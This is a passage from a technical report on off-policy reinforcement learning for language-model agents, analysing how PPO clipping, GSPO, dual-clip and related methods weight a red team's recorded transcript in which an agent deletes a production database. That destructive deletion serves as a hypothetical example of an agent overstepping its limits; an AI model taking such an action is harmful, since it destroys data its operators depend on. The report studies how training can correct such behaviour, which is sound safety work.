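| 50 | 0.000014 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The probability halves about every three batches, and this does not slow down because the coefficient returns to 1 at the start of every batch. With exact weights and a penalty of 1, the first halving took at least 500,000 steps, and each later one took twice as long as the one before.

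*BandPO* (2026) describes the same limit in terms of absolute probability. A fixed clip range limits a token's change in proportion to its old probability, so a token at one in a million can move by at most 0.0000002 in a batch. The paper focuses on rare good actions, which cannot become common quickly under this rule. The rule also makes it hard to undo the effect of wrongly labeling an action as bad. After 100 batches of mistaken 20% decreases, the one-in-a-million token would have a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and would need more than 120 batches of 20% increases to recover. It would also have to appear in the data, and at that probability the agent will almost never produce it by itself.

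The probability can fall by more than 20%, because clipping acts only after the parameters have moved. With a learning rate of 1 and a separate logit for every action, one step would cut the deletion's probability to between 14% and 37% of its previous value. Clipping would then block the next step, but it wouldn't reverse the fall. If the trainer takes only one step per batch, r is always 1 when the trainer calculates the gradient, so clipping never acts and only the learning rate limits the fall. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, notes that clipping can be switched on in such a setup without having any effect.

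Experiments confirm that ratios overshoot the clipping limits. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports ratios from about 0.007 to 4.5 for a simulated four-legged robot trained with ε = 0.1, the setting that worked best, although the clipping range was 0.9 to 1.1. The ratios kept growing with more passes over each batch. Wang and colleagues also saw ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, with a nominal limit of 1.2. These are extremes among many samples, and the typical ratio was presumably much closer to 1. Still, the probability of a record that a trainer reuses in every batch could fall much faster than the table suggests.

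### Decoupled PPO

Hilton and colleagues' decoupled PPO avoids both the accidental zero and the missing correction. They start by moving π_old out of the ratio, which leaves PPO's objective unchanged:

L = (1/π_old) × min( πA, clip(π) × A )

Here clip(π) keeps π between 0.8π_old and 1.2π_old. They then replace the π_old in front with μ, and let the π_old in the clipping limits be any recent policy. Written with r = π/π_old again, the objective becomes

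L = (π_old/μ) × min( rA, clip(r) × A )

When π_old is recomputed from the current model, PPO doesn't clip the deletion example, but the weight in front still reduces the gradient coefficient to 0.000002. Decoupling prevents the clipping but leaves the importance ratio just as small. In their experiments with old data, Hilton and colleagues capped the full ratio π/μ at 100 to avoid numerical problems, but they set no lower limit.

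The small ratio is easier to deal with than a zero because a large penalty can make up for it. With a penalty of a million points for the deletion, the first push is about −2. Clipping stops the probability from falling more than roughly 20% in the first batch, so π_old/μ is 20% smaller in the next one and the push is about −1.6. After ten batches, the push is down to about −0.2. The size of the penalty roughly determines how far the probability falls, and clipping limits how much it falls in any single batch. With a recomputed denominator and no further weight, a penalty of 1 gives a push of −1, even after a hundred batches.

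This version of PPO is practical for large language models. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates text and trains on it in parallel, so a batch can contain text from several versions of the model. Hilton and colleagues had used a moving average of recent parameters for π_old, which increased PPO's computation by 30%. Fu and colleagues considered this too much computation for large models. They instead used the parameters from just before each training step and recomputed the token probabilities when a batch arrived.

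They tested the objective by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics while varying how many versions old the data could be. These are the scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Maximum age of the data, in model versions | Standard PPO | Decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

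Decoupled PPO did better at every age. Fu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the centre of the clip range, because clipping around an old policy keeps the new policy close to a worse one. They ran each setting only once, and standard PPO scored much lower at an age of 4 than at 8, which suggests a lot of noise. Decoupling probably does help, since Hilton and colleagues found the same pattern in video games, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

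Even decoupled PPO performed worse when there was no limit on the age of its training data, and all of that data came from earlier versions of the same model. A red team's transcript is likely to be further from the current policy, and some systems would never train on it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) proposes a filter that rejects trajectories with a high staleness score, which includes a penalty for time spent waiting. An archived deletion would probably be among the first examples such a filter rejected.

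### Changes without a gradient

An example with a zero gradient can still change in probability, because the model uses the same parameters for many tokens and other examples in the batch move them. In the recorded command, the other 39 tokens have a ratio of 1, so PPO does not clip them, and their gradients may lower or raise the probability of the deciding token.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this kind of spillover pushes a ratio further out. They proved that a clipped ratio moves further from 1 after a small enough step if the gradient of the whole batch points in the same direction as the example's own gradient would without clipping. Among a million samples from their benchmark tasks, this condition held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. Momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into later ones, can also push a clipped ratio further from 1.

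This leaves a recorded deletion without any reliable influence, and the risk is greatest if the agent relapses. With the red team's 0.5 in the denominator, r reaches 0.8 only when the current model gives the deletion a probability of 0.4. Below that, the record has no gradient on the deciding token, however fast the probability is rising. At the first pass over a new batch, the coefficients are:

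| Current probability of the deletion | PPO with the red team's probability | PPO with a recomputed denominator and no further weight | Decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0 | 1 | 0.000002 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

In the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the probability of the catastrophic action fluctuated between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. A saved example of that action with a stored probability of 0.5 would have given PPO no gradient against it anywhere in this range. Under decoupled PPO, the same example would have had almost no effect while the action was rare, but would have kept more than half its full weight when the probability peaked.

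## Ratios over tokens, tool calls and whole trajectories

A language model agent issues whole commands but writes them one token at a time, so a trainer can compute the importance ratio for each token, for the complete tool call, or for everything the agent wrote during the task. This choice determines which parts of the recorded deletion the trainer discourages. The examples below always use the red team's recorded probability as the denominator, so r equals ρ.

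### One ratio per token

PPO and GRPO normally compute a separate ratio for every token. The token that names the production database has a ratio of 0.000002, and clipping removes its gradient. The other 39 tokens have a ratio of 1 and the same advantage of −1, so each has a coefficient of 1. The update makes those 39 tokens less likely, including the delete tool's name, options and punctuation, all of which the agent needs to delete temporary files.

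The ordinary tokens get this penalty because they share the command's advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when the reward depends only on the final output, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, regardless of which token caused the damage.

The first update may be mild. The push on a token's own logit is 1 − π(a), so if the model gives each of the 39 tokens a probability of 0.9, each push is 0.1 and the total is 3.9. If each probability is 0.999, the total is 0.039. But the push grows as the probabilities fall, so repeated updates on the same record do more damage.

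Safe attempts can cancel some of the penalty. In the group of eight described earlier, the deletion has an advantage of −2.65 and the seven safe attempts have 0.38 each, so the advantages sum to zero. If all eight commands begin with the same words, the updates to those words' probabilities cancel. The updates don't cancel for tokens after the deciding one, because the text before them differs between attempts. They also don't cancel when the agent words its own commands differently from the red team.

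Other work has found similar side effects. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) measured how penalizing each token of a wrong mathematics answer affects the probability of correct answers. Many of the tokens most harmful to penalize were correct steps in the reasoning, such as "odd" and "prime". For search agents, *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) warns that a uniform penalty could damage response formatting, which would be serious for an agent that can only use its tools through correctly formatted calls.

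A critic, a learned estimate of future reward, could assign the penalty more accurately. Degris and colleagues train theirs to predict the current policy's future reward from the behaviour policy's data. The current policy almost never continues the opening of the command with the production database, so an accurate critic would give the opening tokens an advantage near zero. GRPO has no critic and uses the recorded outcome, so it penalizes the opening tokens for what the red team did next.

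### One ratio per call

If the whole tool call is treated as one action, its ratio is the product of the 40 token ratios, or 0.000002. Every token in the call then has this coefficient, or zero with clipping. The harmless tokens do not receive the misplaced penalty, but the agent learns nothing from the record.

Some methods for agents compute the ratio over a turn, meaning everything the model writes before the environment responds. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) weights each token by the product of the token ratios in its turn. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats the whole response in a turn as one action and clips once per turn.

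A ratio for the whole call also depends on how the command is worded. Suppose the current model gives each of the 39 ordinary tokens 1.4 times the probability that the red team's model gave it. Since 1.4³⁹ is about 500,000, multiplying by the deciding token's ratio of 0.000002 gives about 1. PPO would then give all 40 tokens their full gradient, although the current model is no more likely to choose the production database than before. The ratio is still correct, because the two models are equally likely to write this exact command. But two records of the same deletion can affect training very differently because of their phrasing.

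*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise that weights each token by the product of the ratios up to and including that token. If the deciding token is the 30th, the first 29 tokens have a weight of 1 and the last 11 have a weight of 0.000002. The paper proves that this gives an unbiased gradient when each token has its own advantage. But if the whole command has a single advantage of −1, the first 29 tokens still take the full penalty.

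### The geometric mean in GSPO

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, also uses one ratio for a whole response, but adjusts it for length. For a response of T tokens, the ratio is

s = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO applies PPO's clipping to s, so it either keeps or removes the gradient of the entire response. For the recorded command,

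s = 0.000002^(1/40) ≈ 0.72

Without clipping, every token would have a coefficient of 0.72, including the one that names the production database. For that token, the coefficient is 360,000 times the exact importance weight. Taking the root makes ratios comparable between short and long responses, but weighting the red team's data by the result no longer estimates the on-policy gradient.

Clipping removes this signal, because the ratio of 0.72 is below even PPO's usual lower limit of 0.8, and GSPO's range is usually much narrower. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned GSPO's range separately for four agent tasks, with lower limits of 0.97 for an online shopping task, 0.997 for a household task and a puzzle game, and 0.9997 for mathematics with a Python tool.

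The four ways of computing the ratio compare as follows, again with the deciding token in 30th place and clipping below 0.8:

| Ratio | Deciding token, no clipping | Ordinary tokens, no clipping | Deciding token, with clipping | Ordinary tokens, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token's own | 0.000002 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Product up to the token | 0.000002 | 1 before, 0.000002 after | 0 | 1 before, 0 after |
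| Product over the call | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean over the call | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

Agents often write some reasoning before they issue a command, and this changes the result for GSPO. If all the extra tokens have a ratio of 1, s moves closer to 1 as the response gets longer:

| Tokens in the response | s | Limit 0.8 | Limit 0.97 | Limit 0.997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.720 | clipped | clipped | clipped |
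| 60 | 0.804 | kept | clipped | clipped |
| 400 | 0.968 | clipping off | clipped | clipped |
| 1,000 | 0.987 | clipping off | kept | clipped |
| 5,000 | 0.9974 | clipping off | kept | kept |

Where the table has "kept" or "clipping off", s is inside the range and every token has a coefficient of s. With a limit of 0.8, 20 tokens of reasoning are enough to raise the deciding token's coefficient from 0 to 0.80. The penalty also falls on the reasoning and the rest of the command, but it does reach the deciding token. This works only if the extra tokens have ratios of almost exactly 1. With a limit of 0.997, an average difference of 0.3% per token is enough to clip a response with no unusual tokens.

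The width of the range also strongly affects ordinary training. When Wang and colleagues narrowed it from about 0.01 to 0.001 on either side of 1, success on the household task rose by 3 percentage points. Narrowing it to 0.0001 lowered success by 10 points. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *FlashREINFORCE* that limits of 0.999 and 1.001 on the geometric mean rejected up to 99% of their data, and training collapsed.

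### Products over whole trajectories

A task may take dozens of tool calls and thousands of tokens, and the trajectory's weight is the product of its token ratios. For a 5,000-token trajectory, that product is 0.007 if every token has a ratio of 0.999, and 148 if every ratio is 1.001. These weights differ by a factor of about 20,000, even though each token's ratio is only a tenth of a percent away from 1.

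Random differences are also a problem, even when they average out. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) describes how the average squared weight grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a 40-token tool call, the average squared weight is about 1.1, so the trainer needs roughly 10% more data than with on-policy sampling. For 5,000 tokens, it is about 270,000, and the trainer needs roughly that many times as much data. A few trajectories with huge weights then dominate the batch, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out.

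Most methods avoid such products by correcting only the current token or call. This leaves the mismatch in visited states described earlier. Suppose the agent can reach the production database only by first requesting administrator access, which the red team does half the time and the agent once in a thousand attempts. The exact weight for the deletion is

0.002 × 0.000002 = 0.000000004

while the ratio for the deletion alone is 0.000002, or 500 times larger. Degris and colleagues accept this mismatch in the definition of their objective, which averages the agent's value over the states that the behaviour policy visits. According to *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift* (2019), most off-policy methods with a critic derive from theirs.

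In some problems, a trainer can correct for a mismatch in state frequencies without multiplying action ratios. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) describes an agent walking around a circle of states under two mirror-image policies. The product of their action ratios grows or shrinks exponentially with the length of the walk. But both policies visit all states equally often, so the ratio of their state frequencies is 1 in every state. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (2019) estimates these state ratios during training and uses them to correct the policy's updates.

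This is much less useful for a language model, because its state is the whole text so far. Two different histories never lead to the same state, so the ratio of state frequencies is again the product of all the earlier token ratios.

Correcting one token at a time works well if the two policies are close. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token's ratio as 1 + δ and use the approximation

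(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) … (1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T

Differentiating the left side gives the exact gradient for the whole response, and differentiating the right side gives the usual token-by-token update. The two sides differ only in terms such as δ₁δ₂, which are negligible when every δ is small.

For the deletion, δ is −0.999998 for the deciding token and 0 for the others. Both sides of the approximation equal 0.000002, but their gradients differ greatly. An ordinary token has a coefficient of 0.000002 on the left and 1 on the right. The neglected terms are zero here, but their gradients are not, and including them would cancel almost all of the penalty on the ordinary tokens.

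### Comparisons on agent tasks

Wang and colleagues compared GRPO, with its ratio per token, and GSPO on the four agent tasks. For every task except mathematics, they first trained the models to imitate successful attempts. They then tuned each method until its training was stable. These are the success rates in percent:

| Task | Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 4 billion | 62.4 | 78.6 |
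| Online shopping (WebShop) | 4 billion | 57.7 | 72.5 |
| Box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban) | 4 billion | 83.9 | 82.2 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics, with Python | 4 billion | 30.8 | 38.0 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 8 billion | 50.9 | 79.7 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 8 billion | 74.0 | 83.2 |

GSPO did better on everything except the puzzles. However, each trajectory was split into separate turns before training, so GSPO's "sequence" was a single turn, not the whole task.

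That may explain why Li, Elmahdy and colleagues had less success with sequence-level ratios in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2025). They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over up to three turns. Ordinary PPO improved quickly and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, most of the tokens it clipped were formatting symbols such as angle brackets, and the agent then increasingly failed to produce valid searches.

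Using the geometric mean over each turn reduced the gradient's size by several orders of magnitude, although performance still dropped sharply at times. A version with one ratio for the whole trajectory learned more slowly, reached a lower success rate and got worse towards the end. GSPO also deteriorated late in training. These results and those from ARLArena favour one ratio per turn.

Performance probably depends on more than the size of the unit, though. Li and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO that keeps one ratio per token but shrinks the update when clipping affects a large part of the batch's gradient. It averaged 55.3% on five sets of medical questions, compared with 51.6% for GSPO and 53.9% for their own method with turn-level ratios.

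Hu and colleagues combine the two levels by first rejecting some trajectories entirely, then weighting each token in the rest by its own ratio, without clipping. They measure how far each token's probability has moved between the behaviour policy and the current one, and reject the trajectory if the average exceeds a threshold. In training on mathematics, they compared this with applying the same measure and threshold to individual tokens. Training remained stable for 2,160 steps when they rejected whole trajectories. When they rejected single tokens, the model reached almost the same accuracy on a mathematics competition, 52%, but then fell to 26% by step 1,237. They attribute the collapse to the remaining tokens, which still followed text containing the rejected ones.

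All these experiments used data from recent versions of the same model, so they are weak evidence about a red team's records. In the deletion example, the deciding token scores about 6.2 on Hu and colleagues' measure and the others score 0, so the average over the 40-token command is 0.16. This is above their recommended threshold of 0.05, so the trainer would discard the record. If at least 85 tokens of ordinary reasoning preceded the command, the average would fall below 0.05 and the trainer would use the record. The deciding token would then have a coefficient of 0.000002, and every harmless token around it would have a coefficient of 1.

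## Why large ratios and unweighted negative examples destabilise training

The recorded deletion has almost no effect on training because its importance ratio is only 0.000002. A trainer could leave out the ratio and give the record its full weight. The usual objection is that off-policy training then "explodes", but people use that word for two unrelated problems. One is that a few importance ratios can become enormous, which makes the gradient very noisy. The other is that, without the ratio, a negative example keeps pushing down an action's probability however rare the action has become. The recorded deletion's ratio is too small to cause the first problem, but leaving out the ratio can cause the second.

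### A ratio of 5,000

A ratio is large when the current policy favours an action that the behaviour policy rarely took. Suppose an old version of the agent listed a folder's contents before deleting it only once in 10,000 times, and the current version does so half the time. Each recorded listing then has a ratio of

0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000

The weighted average is still correct, because 0.0001 × 5,000 = 0.5, but it depends on very few records. A trainer needs about 100 of the agent's own attempts, or a million of the old ones, to estimate this part of the gradient with a 10% standard error.

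*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks this problem with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the ratios divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of attempts in the batch if all the ratios are equal, and is close to 1 if one ratio is much larger than the rest combined. A batch of 1,024 old attempts has about a 10% chance of containing a listing. Without one, every ratio is about 0.5 and the effective sample size is 1,024. With one, the listing's ratio is about ten times the sum of the other 1,023, and the effective sample size drops to 1.2. The agent therefore learns nothing about listing folders from most batches, and when a batch does contain a listing, it learns little about anything else.

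In a batch of red-team records, by contrast, half are deletions with a ratio of 0.000002 and half are safe commands with a ratio of about 2, so the effective sample size is 512. Half the batch is wasted because the deletions contribute almost nothing, but no single record dominates the batch.

Huang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with data up to ten updates old. They weighted each solution by the importance ratio for the whole response and capped the weight at 8, which had delayed collapse longer than the other caps and filters they tried. The effective sample size still declined and then collapsed. The trained model moved rapidly away from the version generating the data, and its accuracy fell sharply. In a task that allowed up to five tool calls per attempt, data two updates old were enough to cause a collapse, shortly after a brief spike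 in the size of the gradient.

Their remedy scales the learning rate with the square root of the effective sample size, so that on-policy training keeps the normal rate. For the batch with one listing, this would cut the learning rate to about 3% of normal. They also choose the baseline that minimizes the noise, which is an average of the rewards weighted by the square of each record's ratio times the square of its gradient's size. A record with a ratio of 5,000 therefore moves the baseline almost to its own reward, so its advantage is near zero.

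With both changes, training with tool calls on data up to two updates old reached 27.8% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition in 169 GPU-hours, compared with 26.7% in 420 GPU-hours for fully on-policy training. In another test, training remained stable with data up to 128 updates old. A falling effective sample size may partly be a symptom of drift, since any policy that drifts away from its data will have uneven ratios. A lower learning rate slows every kind of drift, so it could help even if noise weren't the cause. But the remedy targets the noise and prevented the collapse, so noise was probably a large part of the cause.

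### Why PPO doesn't clip a large ratio on a bad action

PPO sets no upper limit on the ratio of an action with a negative advantage, so that training can make the action less likely again if its probability has risen. If a folder listing has a ratio of 5,000 and the attempt containing it later fails, with an advantage of −1, the listing's gradient coefficient has a magnitude of 5,000.

Liu and Chen (2026) argue in *Adaptive-Boundary-Clipping GRPO* that this is reasonable when a critic estimates a separate advantage for each token, because a negative advantage then usually means that the token itself was a mistake. GRPO gives every token in a failed attempt the same negative advantage, so a sensible token, such as the one that starts the folder listing, can have both an advantage with the wrong sign and a huge ratio.

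Dual-clip PPO puts a limit on this. For negative advantages, its objective is

L = max( min( rA, clip(r) × A ), cA )

where c is a constant greater than 1. With c = 3, r = 5,000 and A = −1, the minimum is −5,000 and cA is −3, so L is −3. That is a constant, so its gradient is zero. Dual-clip PPO therefore doesn't reduce the coefficient from 5,000 to 3. It discards the example:

| Ratio r, for a bad action | Exact importance weight | PPO | Dual-clip PPO with c = 3 |
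|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

Liu and Chen's method sets an upper and a lower limit on the importance ratio for each sign of the advantage, and the gradient is zero outside those limits.

Discarding the example is a mistake if the agent's bad behaviour has returned. Suppose the old version deleted the production database once in 10,000 attempts and the current one deletes it half the time. The ratio is again 5,000, but the agent needs a strong correction, and dual-clip PPO removes that correction. Losing it matters less if the trainer also collects new attempts in a sandbox, because about half of them will contain the deletion.

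None of this affects an agent that almost never deletes the database. Its ratio for the deletion is close to zero, where PPO and dual-clip PPO both give a zero gradient.

### Training without a weight

If the trainer drops the ratio, no record can have a coefficient of 5,000, because every coefficient is 1. With an advantage of −1, the objective for the recorded deletion is

−log π(a)

and training tries to make this as large as possible. It is 13.8 when the deletion has a probability of one in a million and 20.7 at one in a billion. It has no maximum, so training can always increase it by making the deletion rarer still.

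Without exact weights, the push on the deletion's logit stays close to 1 however small the deletion's probability gets, whereas exact weights make the push shrink along with the probability.

With a coefficient of 1 and an advantage of −1, the gradient on a single logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however unlikely the token is. The danger is that the token's logit drops by almost the same amount each time the trainer uses the record. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) warns that an accumulation of very unlikely negative tokens may make gradients explode, since the logarithm of their probability goes to minus infinity. But because the gradient on each logit is bounded, the cause of any explosion is probably deeper in the network.

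Researchers have used essentially this objective to try to make models forget private or copyrighted text. The technique, called gradient ascent, increases the ordinary training loss on the unwanted text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed an alternative because gradient ascent can lead to what they call catastrophic collapse.

### The squeezing effect

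Lowering one action's probability raises others, and the softmax formula determines which. Suppose the agent can delete a temporary folder, a folder of old logs or the production database, with probabilities of 0.9, just under 0.1 and 0.000001. Only deleting the database is harmful. At a learning rate of 1, penalizing that deletion lowers its logit by almost 1 and raises the other two logits by their actions' probabilities, about 0.9 and 0.1.

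Each probability is then multiplied by e to the power of its change:

Temporary folder: 0.9 × e^0.9 ≈ 2.214

Old logs: 0.1 × e^0.1 ≈ 0.111

Production database: 0.000001 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.00000037

Dividing by their total, 2.324, gives new probabilities of 0.952, 0.048 and 0.00000016. Further steps against the same record continue the trend:

| Steps | Temporary folder | Old logs | Production database |
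|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The first step halves the probability of deleting the old logs, although the record has nothing to do with them. In absolute terms, this drop is about 60,000 times as large as the drop in the probability of deleting the database. After five steps the agent almost never deletes old logs.

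Researchers call this the squeezing effect. Penalizing an unlikely action lowers the probability of most other actions and raises the probability of whichever action was already the most likely. After a small step against a very rare action, another action gains probability only if its probability was greater than the sum of the squares of all the actions' probabilities. That sum is 0.82 here, so only the temporary folder gains probability.

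Penalizing a common action has the opposite effect. If the same step had penalized the temporary folder, the probabilities would have become 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0000011, and both alternatives would have become more likely. Xi and colleagues derive a more general result for PPO and GRPO, that penalizing likely tokens increases the policy's entropy (how evenly it spreads its probability), while penalizing unlikely tokens reduces it.

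A learning rate of 1 with a separate logit for each action is an extreme case, and real updates are much smaller, but smaller steps only slow the squeeze. If the trainer recomputes PPO's denominator for every batch, clipping stops the push in each batch once the database's probability has fallen by 20%. By then the old logs have lost more than 8% of theirs. After ten such batches, the database's probability has fallen to about a tenth of its original value, and that of the old logs from 0.1 to about 0.04. Fresh attempts may not repair this, because they give the agent no reason to restore the balance if both harmless folders earn the same reward.

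The exact importance weight would have prevented nearly all of this damage. It multiplies the whole step by 0.000002, so the old logs would lose only about a millionth of their probability, and the database's probability would barely change.

### Where the probability goes in a language model

A trainer can't adjust each action's logit separately in a neural network, so probability can move in unexpected ways. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Unintentional Unalignment*, which looks at direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses and widens the gap between the preferred one and the rejected one. The gap can grow even while both become less likely, in which case the lost probability goes to other responses.

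In one experiment, the one-billion-parameter model OLMo was trained on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. The same thing can happen in safety training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

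Razin and colleagues attribute the shift to similarity between the two responses in the model's internal representation. The more similar the responses are, the more probability the preferred one tends to lose. This differs from the squeezing effect, which occurs even when every action has its own logit. Removing the most similar pairs from the data prevented the problem, and worked better than adding a loss that directly raises the preferred response's probability.

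When a trainer pairs a recorded deletion with a safe command, the two commands may differ only in a folder name. The probability that training removes from the deletion could shift to a third command that nobody has checked, a risk the trainer should probably take seriously.

### How the baseline shifts the balance

In on-policy training, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the average gradient. Without importance weights, it does. Let b be the baseline and V_μ the average reward in the recorded data. With a separate logit for each action, the average push on an action's logit is

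μ(a) (R(a) − b) − π(a) (V_μ − b)

If the data come from the current policy (μ = π), the baseline b cancels and the push is π(a)(R(a) − V), as in ordinary policy-gradient training. Otherwise, b determines how much the agent learns from good records and how much from bad ones. A low baseline gives more records a positive advantage, which brings training closer to imitation, while a high baseline gives more records a negative advantage.

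Suppose the red team's records contain the temporary folder 30% of the time, the old logs 20% and the production database 50%. A deleted database earns −1 and the other two outcomes earn 0, so the average reward is −0.5. For an agent that starts with the probabilities used above, four baselines give these results:

| Baseline b | Advantage of the safe choices | Advantage of the deletion | Push on the database's logit | Long-run split between temporary folder and old logs |
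|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.0000005 | 60 : 40 |
| −0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 65 : 35 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 100 : 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 100 : 0 |

With a baseline of −1, the deletion has zero advantage, so the agent only imitates the safe records. Training is stable, but almost nothing pushes the agent away from the database. With a baseline of 0, the safe records have no effect and training consists entirely of penalties. The squeezing effect then moves all the probability to the temporary folder because it was the most likely choice at the start.

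When the baseline is about −0.56 or higher, the agent ends up with a single choice, even though the two safe folders earn the same reward. This threshold is slightly below the average reward in the data. At −0.75, the push on the database is still half as strong as at −0.5, but the agent continues to use both folders. The database's logit still falls without limit, which does no harm here because the positive records keep the two folders' logits balanced.

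GRPO usually uses the group's average reward as its baseline. If a trainer fills a whole group with these stored records and drops the importance weights, the baseline is about −0.5, slightly above the point where the policy starts to collapse onto one action. A baseline below −0.56 would be safer in this example. But the calculation assumes separate logits and an exact average over the data, so it is a poor guide to how much lower the baseline should be for a real language model.

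### Why negative examples are safer on-policy

On-policy data contain plenty of negative examples, yet training on on-policy data is usually much more stable than training on off-policy data. Xi and colleagues trained models with GRPO on data of different ages. On-policy training remained stable, but as the data got older, entropy fell faster, PPO's rule clipped more tokens, and training became erratic and sometimes collapsed suddenly.

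The formula for the average push suggests why. In on-policy training, a frequent mistake produces a strong push that spreads probability over the alternatives, and the push fades as the mistake becomes rare. But a trainer can reuse a stored record of a mistake any number of times, however rarely the agent now makes it. Good results from negative examples in on-policy training are therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely train on a red team's archive at full weight.

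Xi and colleagues provide some direct evidence that unlikely negative tokens harm training. They changed PPO's two clipping limits separately. Performance improved when they raised the upper limit, which let in more unlikely tokens from good answers. Relaxing the lower limit let in more unlikely tokens from bad answers, which made performance worse and entropy fall faster.

This result is weaker evidence against keeping the gradient of a recorded deletion than it appears, because the tokens in the experiment came from failed solutions to reasoning problems, where many of the penalized steps were probably correct. In the recorded deletion, the token that names the production database is the mistake. Penalizing it would still cause the squeezing effect, but it wouldn't also make the agent unlearn a valid step.

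Negative examples also tend to outnumber positive ones. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, tokens from good answers were a minority and contributed less to the loss. They attribute this to models writing longer answers to problems they find hard and failing more often early in training. Their method, BAPO, raises the clipping limits in small steps until positive tokens supply a chosen share of the loss. It trained faster and more stably than GRPO, partly because raising the lower limit removes more of the unlikely negative tokens.

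### Stability at the expense of rare bad actions

Other stabilising methods also reduce the influence of negative examples that are already unlikely under the policy. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces clipping with a smooth curve that reduces the gradient as the ratio moves away from 1, and does so faster for negative tokens. The paper's reason is that penalising a token tends to raise the logits of many inappropriate ones. A higher logit doesn't always mean a higher probability, as with the old logs, but the production database did become 8% more likely when the step penalised the temporary folder instead.

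Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, go further. They calculate the ratio W for the whole response and, for a negative advantage, replace it with

W³ × e^(2(1 − W))

This is 1 when W is 1. For a ratio of 5,000 it is zero for all practical purposes, so it removes the noise from large ratios. For small ratios the cube takes over, and Shen and colleagues chose it deliberately, to avoid excessive penalties on responses that the policy already dislikes. (For positive advantages they use a square, which is milder.)

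The method works well in ordinary training. When each large batch was split into eight successive updates, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with the method averaged 70.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for GSPO and 57.0% for GRPO. On an eight-billion-parameter model, it only tied with *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, at 60.9%.

For the recorded deletion, however, W is 0.000002 and the new weight is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. A penalty of a million points produces a push of about −2 with exact importance weights, but only about −6 × 10⁻¹¹ with the new weight.

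## V-trace and related corrections for the value function

An importance weight adjusts how strongly an example moves the policy, but it doesn't correct the advantage it multiplies, which off-policy data can also distort. V-trace, which DeepMind researchers developed for game-playing agents, corrects both the policy update and the advantage. It controls large ratios well, but it leaves the recorded deletion with a weight of 0.000002.

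### What a critic learns from a red team

A value function, V(x), gives the average total reward a policy collects from state x onwards. Methods such as PPO train a critic to estimate it and use the estimate as the baseline for calculating advantages. The estimate also stands in for rewards that have not arrived yet, so the reward for one step plus the estimated value of the next state predicts the total reward that follows an action.

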